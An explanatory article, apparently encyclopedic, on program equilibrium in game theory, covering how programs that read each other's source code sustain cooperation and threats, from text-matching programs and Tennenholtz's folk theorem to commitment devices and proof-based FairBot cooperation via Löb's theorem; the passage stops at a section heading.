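# Program equilibrium as a theory of threats between agents that read each other's source code

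## Games played by programs that can read each other

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each player submits a computer program, which reads the other players' programs and then chooses that player's move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) and showed that such programs can keep two self-interested players cooperating in a game where each would otherwise betray the other. Each program is written to penalize the other player for submitting a different program. A penalty can back a greedy demand as well as a fair one, so program equilibrium is a theory of threats as much as a theory of cooperation.

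The word "program" can cover more than software. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also includes company bylaws, government constitutions and the weights of an AI model, provided the other side can inspect them. Some of the literature uses the term "open-source games", which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) treats as a synonym for "program games".

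### The base game

The base game is the ordinary game underneath, the one whose actions and payoffs are at stake before anybody writes a program. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Tennenholtz's version, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other opens theirs. Opening the space is cooperation (C) and keeping it closed is defection (D). A payoff table puts numbers on this:

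| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

One player picks the row and the other picks the column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and its value is the average payoff. A player who tosses a coin to choose between C and D averages 2.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector.

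Whatever the column player does, the row player earns exactly one more by defecting (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1), so D strictly dominates C. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only one here, because putting any probability on C lowers a player's expected payoff. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each instead of 0. Moving to it would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, but neither player can make that change alone.

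Threats call for a measure of how badly one player can hurt another. A player's threat point, or minimax value, is the payoff to which the other player can hold them when they respond as well as possible. For player 1 it is

v₁ = min over s₂ of (max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two players' mixed strategies and u₁ is player 1's average payoff. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma player 2 cooperates with probability q. Player 1's best response is to defect, which pays 3q. Player 2 makes that as small as possible by setting q to zero, so the threat point is 0, and by symmetry it is 0 for player 2 as well. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their threat point. Mutual cooperation clears that bar and mutual defection just meets it. The outcome in which one player exploits the other fails, since −1 lies below 0.

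### The program game

In the program game built on this base game, each player's only decision is which program to submit. Each program takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an action or a mixed strategy. The base game's table then gives the payoffs for the two actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs, one per player, such that no player gains by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

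Every program has to halt, that is, finish and output an action, because a pair of programs that runs forever has no payoff. The statistician J. V. Howard (1988) pointed out in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that programs can easily fail to do so. The natural way to deal with an opponent whose code one can read is to simulate it, but if both programs try this, each runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, without end. Howard therefore imposed a time limit. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops. The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gave each player a default action in case their machine never produces a valid one. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs in which every program halts on every other. The choice among these rules matters little for a program that only compares texts, but a good deal for more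 sophisticated ones.

Letting programs read each other adds equilibria but does not remove mutual defection. A program that always defects ignores what it reads, so its opponent faces a fixed action, as in the base game, and does best by defecting too. Two copies of this program therefore form a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium.

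The program that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium is *cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, otherwise defect*. If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits any other program, the texts differ, so player 2's program defects and player 1 gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Both are less than 2, so player 1 has no reason to change programs, and neither does player 2. Player 1 can't get 3 by defecting while player 2 cooperates, because changing the program to defect also changes the text that player 2's program checks. For the same reason, the program never cooperates with a defector. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), call this property being unexploitable.

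A program can't recognise its own copy by storing its whole text for comparison, because it would have to store the stored text too, and so on. Tennenholtz avoids this problem with a language that has a built-in command for comparing the two submitted files. He traces the idea to John von Neumann, who observed that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Howard's program, which is 37 lines of BASIC, works without such a command. It consists of instructions followed by a quotation of those same instructions. To test another program, it checks that the first part matches the quotation and that the rest is the same passage again in quotation marks, so it doesn't have to contain a copy of its whole text.

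Howard also imagined a tournament between five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other once. In his version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each player 1. Each defector scores 9 points from its nine games. Each self-recognising program scores 2 points against each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

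A text-matching program, which cooperates only if the other program is written exactly as expected, works only for players who have settled on the wording beforehand. If one player adds a few spaces to the program and to the quotation it checks against, the new version cooperates with its own copies but defects against the original. Later authors replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof about the other program, or with a simulation designed to stop.

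Several people arrived at the one-line program independently. R. Preston McAfee expressed it as a formula in the theory of computable functions in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard learned of that paper only when his own article was about to go to print. Howard took the setting from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's full text) written on their foreheads. LaVictoire and colleagues note that Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

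Rubinstein restated the result for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He pointed out that a machine can follow the rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" but not "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates", because the latter doesn't determine an action when both players adopt it. He also noted that the construction extends beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma and left the proof as an exercise. Tennenholtz extended it to games with any number of players and proved a folk theorem, which says roughly that programs can enforce any achievable payoffs that are individually rational.

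### Threats, promises and commitments

The one-line program combines a promise and a threat. "Cooperate if the other program is identical" is the promise. "Otherwise defect" is the threat, an instruction to harm the other player if that player does not do a stated thing. Here the stated thing is submitting the same program, and the harm is a fall in payoff from 2 to 0 or less.

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished commitments from threats decades before anyone put them into code. He started with the plain commitment in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956). Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. Paying more than $16,000 is now a bad deal for the buyer, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Such a commitment is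 unconditional and amounts to moving first, whereas a threat fixes in advance how one will react to the other side's move (Schelling, 1980, *The Strategy of Conflict*). The program that always defects is a commitment in this sense. The one-line program fixes a reaction, even though the players submit their programs at the same time, because each program's action depends on the other's text.

A promise also fixes a reaction, but one that the other party welcomes and could hold the promiser to. Threats often need an accompanying promise. In Schelling's example, a government that wants to bring spies into the open must not only vow to hunt them down but also offer immunity to those who come forward, who would otherwise gain nothing by doing so. He concluded that threats and promises are best treated as two aspects of a single tactic of conditional commitment. The one-line program supports this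 conclusion, because without the promise it would always defect, and the other player would have no reason to cooperate.

Schelling used "threat" more narrowly, for an act that the threatener would rather not carry out when the time came. He preferred "warning" for an act that the threatener would want to carry out anyway. By that standard "otherwise defect" is a warning, since defecting against a player who deviates gives a higher payoff than cooperating with them. The player gives something up only in the program's promise to cooperate, which yields 2 when defecting against a cooperator would yield 3.

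Carrying out a threat, in Schelling's narrow sense of the word, leaves the punisher worse off than not punishing. The well-known objection to such threats is that once the victim has refused, the harm can no longer change the victim's mind, so a sensible threatener won't inflict it, and a sensible victim, foreseeing this, will refuse. Subgame perfection, a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium, formalizes this objection by requiring that every player's plan still be worth following at every later choice. People try to make such threats credible by staking their reputation, sending an agent with visible instructions that nobody can change in time, or wording the threat so tightly that it leaves no room for discretion. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, and remarked that the real world has no such simple, universal device.

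A program game provides this commitment by construction, because the player decides only once, when submitting the program. The player can't reconsider when the punishment is due, and the other program has already had the chance to read the clause that orders it. Including the clause does the player no harm as long as the other side complies, because it never runs. If a player deletes the clause from the one-line program, the text no longer matches and the other program defects. All of this assumes that the program on display is the one that runs and that its output is the move. If an owner could cancel the punishment afterwards, the old objection would apply again.

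### The attack game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst a player can do to the other is defect, which they wanted to do anyway. The game therefore can't be used to study threats that would also hurt the player who carries them out. The attack game adds a third action, H, which harms both the other player and the one who takes it. A lone attacker gets −2 and the target gets −3, whether the target cooperates or defects. If both attack, each gets −4.

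| | C | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −3, −2 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | −3, −2 |
| **H** | −2, −3 | −2, −3 | −4, −4 |

Without programs, the new action does not change the Nash equilibrium. Attacking yields −2, −2 and −4 against C, D and H respectively, while defecting yields 3, 0 and −3. D therefore strictly dominates H, so no player attacks with positive probability in any Nash equilibrium. Removing H leaves the original Prisoner's Dilemma, whose only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, with a payoff of 0 for each player.

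Each player's threat point, however, falls from 0 to −3. If player 2 attacks, player 1 gets −3 by cooperating or defecting and −4 by attacking back, so player 1 can do no better than −3. Player 2 cannot force a lower payoff, because a player who defects always gets at least −3.

Attacking also hurts the attacker, who gets −2 instead of 0 against a defector. With these payoffs the target loses more than the attacker, 3 against 2, but the threat does not depend on that difference. Schelling argued that a threat can be plausible even if it would not hurt the victim more than the threatener, because what matters is whether the victim believes that the threatener is bound to act. Similarly, the threat point would stay at −3 even if a lone attacker lost 20 instead of 2, since it is calculated only from the target's payoffs.

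A player can now write *cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, otherwise attack*. Two copies of this program are again an equilibrium, because a deviator gets at most −3. The threat of defection was already enough to sustain cooperation, but the threat of attack can also support outcomes that the milder threat could not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome that pays one player 3 and the other −1 was not individually rational, because the exploited player could secure 0 by defecting. In the attack game, the exploited player can secure only −3, so a payoff of −1 is above the threat point.

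## Calculating which outcomes threats can enforce

In the attack game, a payoff of −1 is above the exploited player's threat point of −3. Tennenholtz's folk theorem extends this comparison to every outcome of every finite game. A list of payoffs, one per player, can result from a program equilibrium if and only if the payoffs are feasible and individually rational. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state the theorem in this two-way form in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Such payoffs are enforceable, and a program's demand is the outcome it insists on by threatening punishment.

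The name "folk theorem" comes from repeated games, where many game theorists knew a result of this kind before anyone published it. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any arrangement by punishing whoever breaks it in later rounds. Programs can punish a violation in the same round because each one reads the others before it acts. This makes punishment possible even in a game played only once, which would otherwise seem to leave no room for it, as *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) notes.

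### The program behind the theorem

The two-player formula for the threat point extends to any number of players. For player i it is

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of (max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)),

where s₋ᵢ is a list of mixed strategies, one for each of the other players. Those players randomise independently, so that one player's coin toss carries no information about another's. Tennenholtz defines "feasible" with the same restriction: payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by each choosing a mixed strategy and drawing from it independently.

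To prove the theorem, Tennenholtz writes a single program for every player to submit. In a game with n players it starts by storing n² strategies. The entry X(i, i) is player i's part in the demand. The entry X(i, j), for two different players, is what player j does if player i submits some other program. It is player j's share of the strategies that hold player i to vᵢ. The program then works as follows:

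1. It goes through the players in order, from 1 to n, skipping its own owner.
2. It compares each player's text with its own. At the first mismatch, say with player i, it plays the owner's share of the punishment for player i and stops.
3. If every text matches, it plays the owner's part in the demand.

All the players submit the same text, but their programs can do different things because the language has a command that returns the submitting player's number.

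A three-player game from Cooper and colleagues shows why the program needs a separate punishment for each possible deviator. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave things alone or impose a fine, which takes 3 from player 2 and gives it to player 3, or the reverse. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 imposes no fine, everybody gets 6. To demand that outcome, the program stores these strategies:

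| Who deviated | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | no fine | cooperate | cooperate |
| Player 1 | – | defect | defect |
| Player 2 | fine player 2 | – | defect |
| Player 3 | fine player 3 | defect | – |

Suppose player 2 submits a program that always defects. Player 1's program skips player 1, finds that player 2's text does not match, and fines player 2. Player 3's program finds that player 1's text matches but player 2's does not, so it defects. Player 2 gets 8 from defecting, loses 3 to the fine and receives nothing from player 3, ending with 5 instead of 6. Either punishment alone would have left player 2 with 8, so both are needed. Player 1 also has to identify the deviator, because fining the wrong player would reward the deviator.

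If two players deviate at once, the remaining programs punish only the one with the lower number. This is enough for the theorem, because an equilibrium only has to deter players who deviate alone. The construction doesn't prevent two players from profiting by deviating together.

### Why the test is exact

One half of the proof shows that every feasible and individually rational list of payoffs is enforceable. All the players submit the program with mixed strategies that produce those payoffs stored as the demand. The texts match, so the programs play the demand. If player i submits a different text, every other program plays its share of the punishment for player i. By the definition of the threat point, player i then gets at most vᵢ, whatever the new program does. The demand already gives player i at least vᵢ, so the deviation brings no gain.

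Tennenholtz spells out only this half. The other half is that no program equilibrium can produce any other payoffs. The payoffs of a program equilibrium are feasible by definition, because each program outputs a mixed strategy and the draws are independent.

To prove individual rationality, suppose that player i gets less than vᵢ in some program equilibrium. Programs in Tennenholtz's language can check whether two submitted texts are the same, but they can't examine what a text instructs. The other programs therefore respond with the same mixed strategies s₋ᵢ to any text from player i that matches nobody else's. Player i can submit a program that plays the best reply to s₋ᵢ, adding a redundant command if the text would otherwise match another player's. This program earns the maximum of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) over sᵢ, which is at least vᵢ because vᵢ is the smallest value that this maximum can take. Player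 i therefore gains by switching programs, which contradicts the assumption that the original programs were in equilibrium.

This argument would not work in a richer language, where the other programs could tailor their response to the deviator's instructions. With two players, player i can instead submit a program that ignores its input and plays the mixed strategy with the best worst-case payoff. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a two-player game this payoff equals the threat point, so player i again secures vᵢ. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) uses a constant strategy in this way to prove half of a related theorem about strategies that respond to the other player's action.

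That substitute has one loophole, since a program might respond to a deviator by running forever. This can't happen in Tennenholtz's language, which has no loops. For their negative results about simulation, Cooper and colleagues close the loophole by requiring that if the programs halt against each other, they still halt after one player switches to another program that halts at least as reliably.

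### The plain dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma without the attack, each player's cooperation costs that player 1 and gives the other player 3. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, the average payoffs are

u₁ = 3q − p and u₂ = 3p − q.

Both threat points are 0, so an outcome is enforceable exactly when neither player's payoff is negative. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, as do many less equal outcomes.

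Suppose the programs require player 2 to always cooperate and player 1 to cooperate with probability 0.4. Player 1 gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 and player 2 gets 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Each program punishes deviation by defecting. If player 2 submits any other program, player 1 defects and player 2 gets at most 0, so player 2 does best to submit the required program even though it lets player 1 exploit them. Player 1 has no reason to deviate either, because their payoff would fall from 2.6 to at most 0.

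Player 1 can demand slightly more. If player 2 always cooperates, player 2's payoff is 3p − 1, which is at least 0 only if p is at least one third. At p = 0.3, player 2 would get −0.1 and would do better to submit a program that always defects. At exactly one third, player 1 gets 2⅔ and player 2 gets 0. No enforceable outcome gives player 1 more, because individual rationality for player 2 requires p ≥ q/3. That limits u₁ to at most 3q − q/3 = 8q/3, which is largest when q = 1.

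The threat of defection therefore supports a wide range of splits, and the lopsided ones reduce the players' total payoff. When player 1 lowers p from 1 to 0.4, player 1 gains 0.6 and player 2 loses 1.8, which still leaves player 2 slightly better off than under mutual defection. In the plain dilemma, no demand can leave a player worse off than the base game's only Nash equilibrium, because the threat point and the equilibrium payoff are both 0.

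### The attack game

Adding the attack lowers the threat point from 0 to −3 but leaves the equilibrium payoff at 0. The table below lists demands player 1 could make, starting with player 1 cooperating fully and ending with player 1 not cooperating at all. Player 2 always cooperates.

| Player 1 cooperates with probability | Payoffs | Plain dilemma | Attack game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | enforceable | enforceable |
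| 0.4 | 2.6, 0.2 | enforceable | enforceable |
| 1/3 | 2.67, 0 | enforceable | enforceable |
| 0.2 | 2.8, −0.4 | not enforceable | enforceable |
| 0 | 3, −1 | not enforceable | enforceable |

The limit of one third no longer applies, so player 1 can demand that player 2 always cooperate while player 1 always defects. The program stores defection and cooperation as the demanded actions, and attack as the punishment on both sides. If player 2 submits any other program, player 1's program attacks and player 2 gets at most −3, so accepting −1 is the best reply. Player 1 has no reason to deviate, since 3 is the highest payoff in the game.

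Player 2 would have received 0 if the players had been unable to submit programs that read each other. Punishing would also leave player 1 worse off than not punishing. The theorem ignores this loss because the program has already committed player 1 to carrying out the threat.

Threats can also enforce outcomes that hurt both players. Suppose the demand is that player 2 defects while player 1 flips a coin to decide whether to attack or defect. The payoffs are −2 for player 1 and −3 for player 2 when player 1 attacks, and 0 for both when player 1 defects. On average, player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets −1.5. Both averages are above −3, so the demand passes the test. Both players would prefer mutual defection, which they would have reached without programs, but neither can get there alone. If player 1 submits a program that always defects, the texts differ, so player 2's program attacks and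 player 1 gets −3 instead of −1. Player 2 faces the same punishment for deviating.

A program equilibrium can leave both players with payoffs as low as the threat point, −3 each. If each player attacks with probability x and otherwise defects, each averages x² − 5x, which equals −3 when x is about 0.7. A program equilibrium can't enforce mutual attack, which gives each player −4, because either player could secure −3 by submitting a program that always defects.

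The theorem shows that these bad outcomes are possible, not that they are likely. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation are also program equilibria of the attack game, and the theorem does not determine which of the many equilibria the players will reach.

Comparing the two games shows that a new way to harm someone can enlarge the set of enforceable outcomes even if nobody ever uses it. In the equilibrium with payoffs 3 and −1, player 1 always defects and player 2 always cooperates, so neither ever attacks. The attack matters only through its effect on the threat point. With it available, the punisher minimises the other player's payoff over a longer list of actions, so the minimum can fall but never rise.

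The enforceable outcomes also depend on which player can attack. If only player 1 could attack, player 2's threat point would be −3 and player 1's would stay at 0. Player 1 could still demand the outcome with payoffs of 3 and −1, but player 2 could not demand the one with payoffs of −1 and 3. The outcome with payoffs of −1 and −1.5 would no longer be enforceable, because player 1 could secure 0.

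The attacker's own losses don't change the target's threat point, but they can affect whether an outcome that includes an attack is enforceable. If a lone attacker lost 20 instead of 2, player 1's average payoff from the coin toss between attack and defection would be −10. That is below −3, so the outcome would no longer be enforceable.

### Payoffs that need a shared coin

Tennenholtz's requirement that players randomise independently excludes nothing in the plain dilemma, where independent choices of p and q already produce every average of the four cells. In other games it excludes some of the most attractive outcomes. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give this example:

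| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can secure 2 by fighting, so both threat points are 2. A fair arrangement is to toss one coin and let the winner fight while the loser relinquishes, which gives each player 5 on average. Players who toss separate coins can't do this. If each fights with probability x, each averages 2x² + 10x(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of 3⅛ at x = 5/8. This is less than 5 because both fight about 39 percent of the time and both relinquish about 14 percent of the time. A payoff of 5 each is therefore not feasible in Tennenholtz's sense, although it is well above both threat points.

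Kalai and colleagues prove that for any finite two-player game, there is one set of commitment devices whose equilibria produce every individually rational payoff pair, including pairs that require the players to correlate their actions. A commitment device selects a player's action in response to the other player's device. The category is broad and includes programs, lawyers with known habits and binding newspaper advertisements.

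The players have no trusted third party to toss the coin, and neither would trust the other to do it, so they can use a jointly controlled lottery. In a simple version, each player writes 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If they differ, the roles are reversed. Either player can make this a fair coin toss by picking 1 or 2 with equal probability, no matter what the other writes.

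In the general construction each player submits three things:

- a description of the lottery over outcomes that the player wants to use;
- a number r between 0 and 1;
- a fallback action.

If the two lotteries are identical, the devices add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and use it to draw an outcome from the lottery. Each device then plays its part in that outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3. If the lottery assigns numbers up to one half to "player 1 fights, player 2 relinquishes", player 1's device fights and player 2's device relinquishes. If the two lotteries differ, each device plays its fallback action.

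In equilibrium both players name the same lottery, pick a number r uniformly at random, and draw the fallback from the mixed strategy that holds the other player to their threat point. Because player 2's number is uniformly random, the draw that settles the lottery is too, whatever number player 1 chooses, so player 1 can't gain by choosing a particular number. If player 1 names a different lottery, player 2 plays the fallback, which gives player 1 at most v₁, no more than an individually rational agreement would.

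All this depends on secrecy. A device that could read the other side's number before choosing its own could influence the draw, and one that could read the fallback action could prepare for it. Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices from the permitted set. They also sketch how to replace the sealed envelope with cryptography. Each player openly submits a very large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract depends on whether the two counts match. Until a player reveals the factors of their number, nobody else can feasibly tell how many it has.

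Kalai and colleagues attribute the larger set of payoffs to when the randomisation happens. In their model, each player randomises over which device to submit, and the device then selects a definite action. Tennenholtz's players submit a definite program, which may then randomise on its own. For players who run programs, the difference is whether the programs have a trustworthy source of shared randomness.

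### What opting out protects

Kalai and colleagues also require commitment to be voluntary. Each player must be able to play any action in the base game without making a commitment. A player who opts out in this way plays the chosen action regardless of the other player's device. That device can detect that the player has opted out, but not which action the player has chosen.

Keeping the action hidden helps in games where a player needs to be unpredictable. In a variant of the fighting game, one player sets a trend by choosing between two styles, and the other tries to copy it. The trend setter gets 3 if the styles differ and 1 if they match. By choosing a style at random and in secret, the trend setter secures an average of 2. If the copier's device could read the choice, it would match every time, and the trend setter could secure only 1.

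A player who declines to commit can still be punished for declining. In the attack game, suppose that player 1 proposes the outcome with payoffs 3 and −1, with attack as the fallback, and player 2 declines to commit and defects. The lotteries don't match, so player 1's device attacks and player 2 gets −3. Opting out therefore guarantees player 2 only the threat point of −3, not the 0 from the base game's equilibrium. Guaranteeing that 0 would require a rule against devices harming a player for opting out, and the definition of "voluntary" contains no such rule. The theorem therefore covers extortion as well as fair coin tosses, because it applies to every individually rational payoff pair, and a weapon lowers the minimum payoff that counts as individually rational.

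### Punishers who coordinate

With three or more players, a shared source of chance affects the threat points as well as the feasible payoffs. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) works this out for a version of odds and evens in which three players each show "one" or "two". If two match and the third does not, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays.

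Suppose players 2 and 3 want to hurt player 1 and can coordinate. They toss one coin and both show "one" or both show "two". Whatever player 1 shows, it matches theirs half the time, and player 1 loses nothing. The other half of the time player 1 loses 2, so player 1's average payoff is −1.

Without coordination, players 2 and 3 can't push player 1 below 0. Let y and z be the probabilities with which they show "one". If player 1 shows "two", player 1 gets an average of y + z − 4yz. Since 4yz is never more than (y + z)², this average is at least 0 whenever y + z is 1 or less. If y + z is more than 1, the same reasoning applies to showing "one". Player 1's threat point is therefore 0 against independent punishers and −1 against coordinated ones. Coordinated punishers can't push player 1 below −1, because player 1 can guarantee an average of at least −1 by showing "one" or "two" with equal probability.

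*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) shows how large this effect can get in games where a team plays against a single adversary and payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With n players, including the adversary, and m actions each, a team that coordinates its random draws can guarantee itself up to m^(n−2) times as much as one that can't, and some games reach that limit. With ten actions each, the limit is 10 for three players and 100 for four.

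Coordination also makes the punishment easier to calculate. Whoever writes Tennenholtz's program must first work out the strategies it stores. For two players, or for punishers who coordinate, this means solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For independent punishers the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Basilico and colleagues calculate that one approximation method needs more than 2⁸⁷ steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in a three-player game with ten actions each.

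The punishers' shared coin must stay hidden from the victim. In odds and evens, a victim who knew that players 2 and 3 were about to show "one" would show "one" too and lose nothing. Cooper and colleagues give every program, including the deviator's, the same random sequence, so they keep the threat point for independent punishers. Kalai and colleagues remark that their jointly controlled lottery extends to more players, with the punishers jointly drawing the punishment. For repeated games, *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) has the punishers exchange an encrypted random seed through their moves. The victim sees the moves but can't decode them, and the punishers then use the seed to generate the same random choices. A program game played once has no earlier rounds in which to send such a message.

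Programs that do more than compare texts might not need a shared coin. Suppose the programs of players 2 and 3 can work out the probability with which player 1's program shows "one", and then both show "two" if that probability is at least one half and "one" if it is less. Any fixed mixture then earns player 1 at most −1, even though players 2 and 3 toss no coins. So with three or more players, the proof that everybody gets at least the independent threat point relies on Tennenholtz's restricted language, and programs that are better at reading code can make threats harsher as well as more precise.

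### The cost of a stray space

Everything so far assumes that the players submit exactly the same text. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the one-line program for the Prisoner's Dilemma CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots will not cooperate if one has a few extra spaces. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), they will also defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Cooper and colleagues call these equilibria "extremely fragile".

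The harm from a mismatch depends on the punishment. Suppose both players want mutual cooperation, but one accidentally types an extra space. In the plain dilemma, both programs defect, and each player gets 0 instead of 2. In the attack game, if the programs store attack as the punishment, each treats the other as a deviator and both attack. Each player gets −4, which is worse than either could have suffered by openly defying the other's demand and defecting. The harsher threat can enforce more outcomes, but it also makes a typing error more harmful.

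Agreeing on the outcome does not prevent this, because two players who both want to cooperate may store different punishments or list the same strategies in a different order, and then their texts will differ. The devices of Kalai and colleagues allow more differences, because they compare only the two lotteries and not the numbers or the fallback actions. But a lottery that gives one player 50 percent still does not match one that gives 50.01 percent. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real-estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one, and a mismatch has no other consequence. They think the parties would be very unlikely to choose the same contract without talking first, but probably would if they could talk.

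A natural repair is to compare the programs' behaviour instead of their text, so that an extra space or a change of programming language makes no difference. Van der Hoek and colleagues consider a program that cooperates if the other program behaves the same way it does. They point out that checking this is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same.

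## Threats triggered by a failed search for a proof

A program can search for a formal proof, no longer than a fixed limit, that the other program will comply. This is a narrower task than comparing behaviour in full, which is undecidable, and the search always ends because only finitely many texts are that short. If the program finds a proof, it complies too. Otherwise, it carries out its punishment.

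LaVictoire and colleagues called the Prisoner's Dilemma version FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the same program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, or an extension of it. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so "this program cooperates when it reads that one" becomes a statement of arithmetic. The method relies on the axioms being sound, meaning that everything they prove is true. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, so soundness guarantees that the other program does cooperate. This makes DUPOC unexploitable, like the text-matching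 program, but a stray space or a different programming language need not prevent it from cooperating.

DUPOC defects against a program that always defects, whatever its limit, because the false statement that the program cooperates has no proof. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as long as the limit is high enough for the short proof. Critch and colleagues point out that 10 characters are too few to prove even that an unconditional defector defects, while a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, are plenty.

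### Why two such programs cooperate

When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. Both programs do cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft of 2012. This is counterintuitive because neither program has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs must defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome, and about 95 percent of them predicted defection.

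The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □p for "there is a proof of p" and ⊢ for "the axioms prove". Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ □p → p, then ⊢ p.

By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if p is provable, then p is true", then they prove p. This is surprising because the quoted statement sounds harmless for any p, yet the axioms can prove it only when they also prove p.

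Now take two FairBots with different texts. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. LaVictoire and colleagues derive cooperation as follows:

1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B.
2. Together these give ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
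4. Steps 2 and 3 give ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ (A and B).

A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists, both searches find it, and both programs cooperate. The derivation uses only what each program does once it finds a proof, so their source code can differ. The programs can even use different axioms, as long as they share enough to carry out these steps.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the argument avoids an endless regress in which each program proves that the other proves that the first proves something. It starts with a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then p". Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then "if Ψ is provable, then p" is also provable, and so is "Ψ is provable", because a proof can be checked step by step from the axioms. Together these give a proof of p, and the theorem assumes that if p is provable, then p is true. So if Ψ is provable,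 then p is true. This proves Ψ, because Ψ is equivalent to that statement. Since Ψ is therefore provable, p is true.

Two copies of DUPOC also form a program equilibrium. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so a player who submits a different program gets 2, 0 or −1, and never the 3 from defecting against a cooperator.

If a program were written to defect after proving that the other will cooperate, the other would have a different text to read, as with the text-matching program. It would find no proof of cooperation and would defect as well. This answers the objection that a program with such a proof should take advantage of it and defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* sharpens that objection by placing the two programs on computers in separate rooms, where they print their moves at the same moment and neither printout can influence the other.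 The answer still holds, because each program's move depends on the text it reads and not on the other's printout.

### Proofs of limited length

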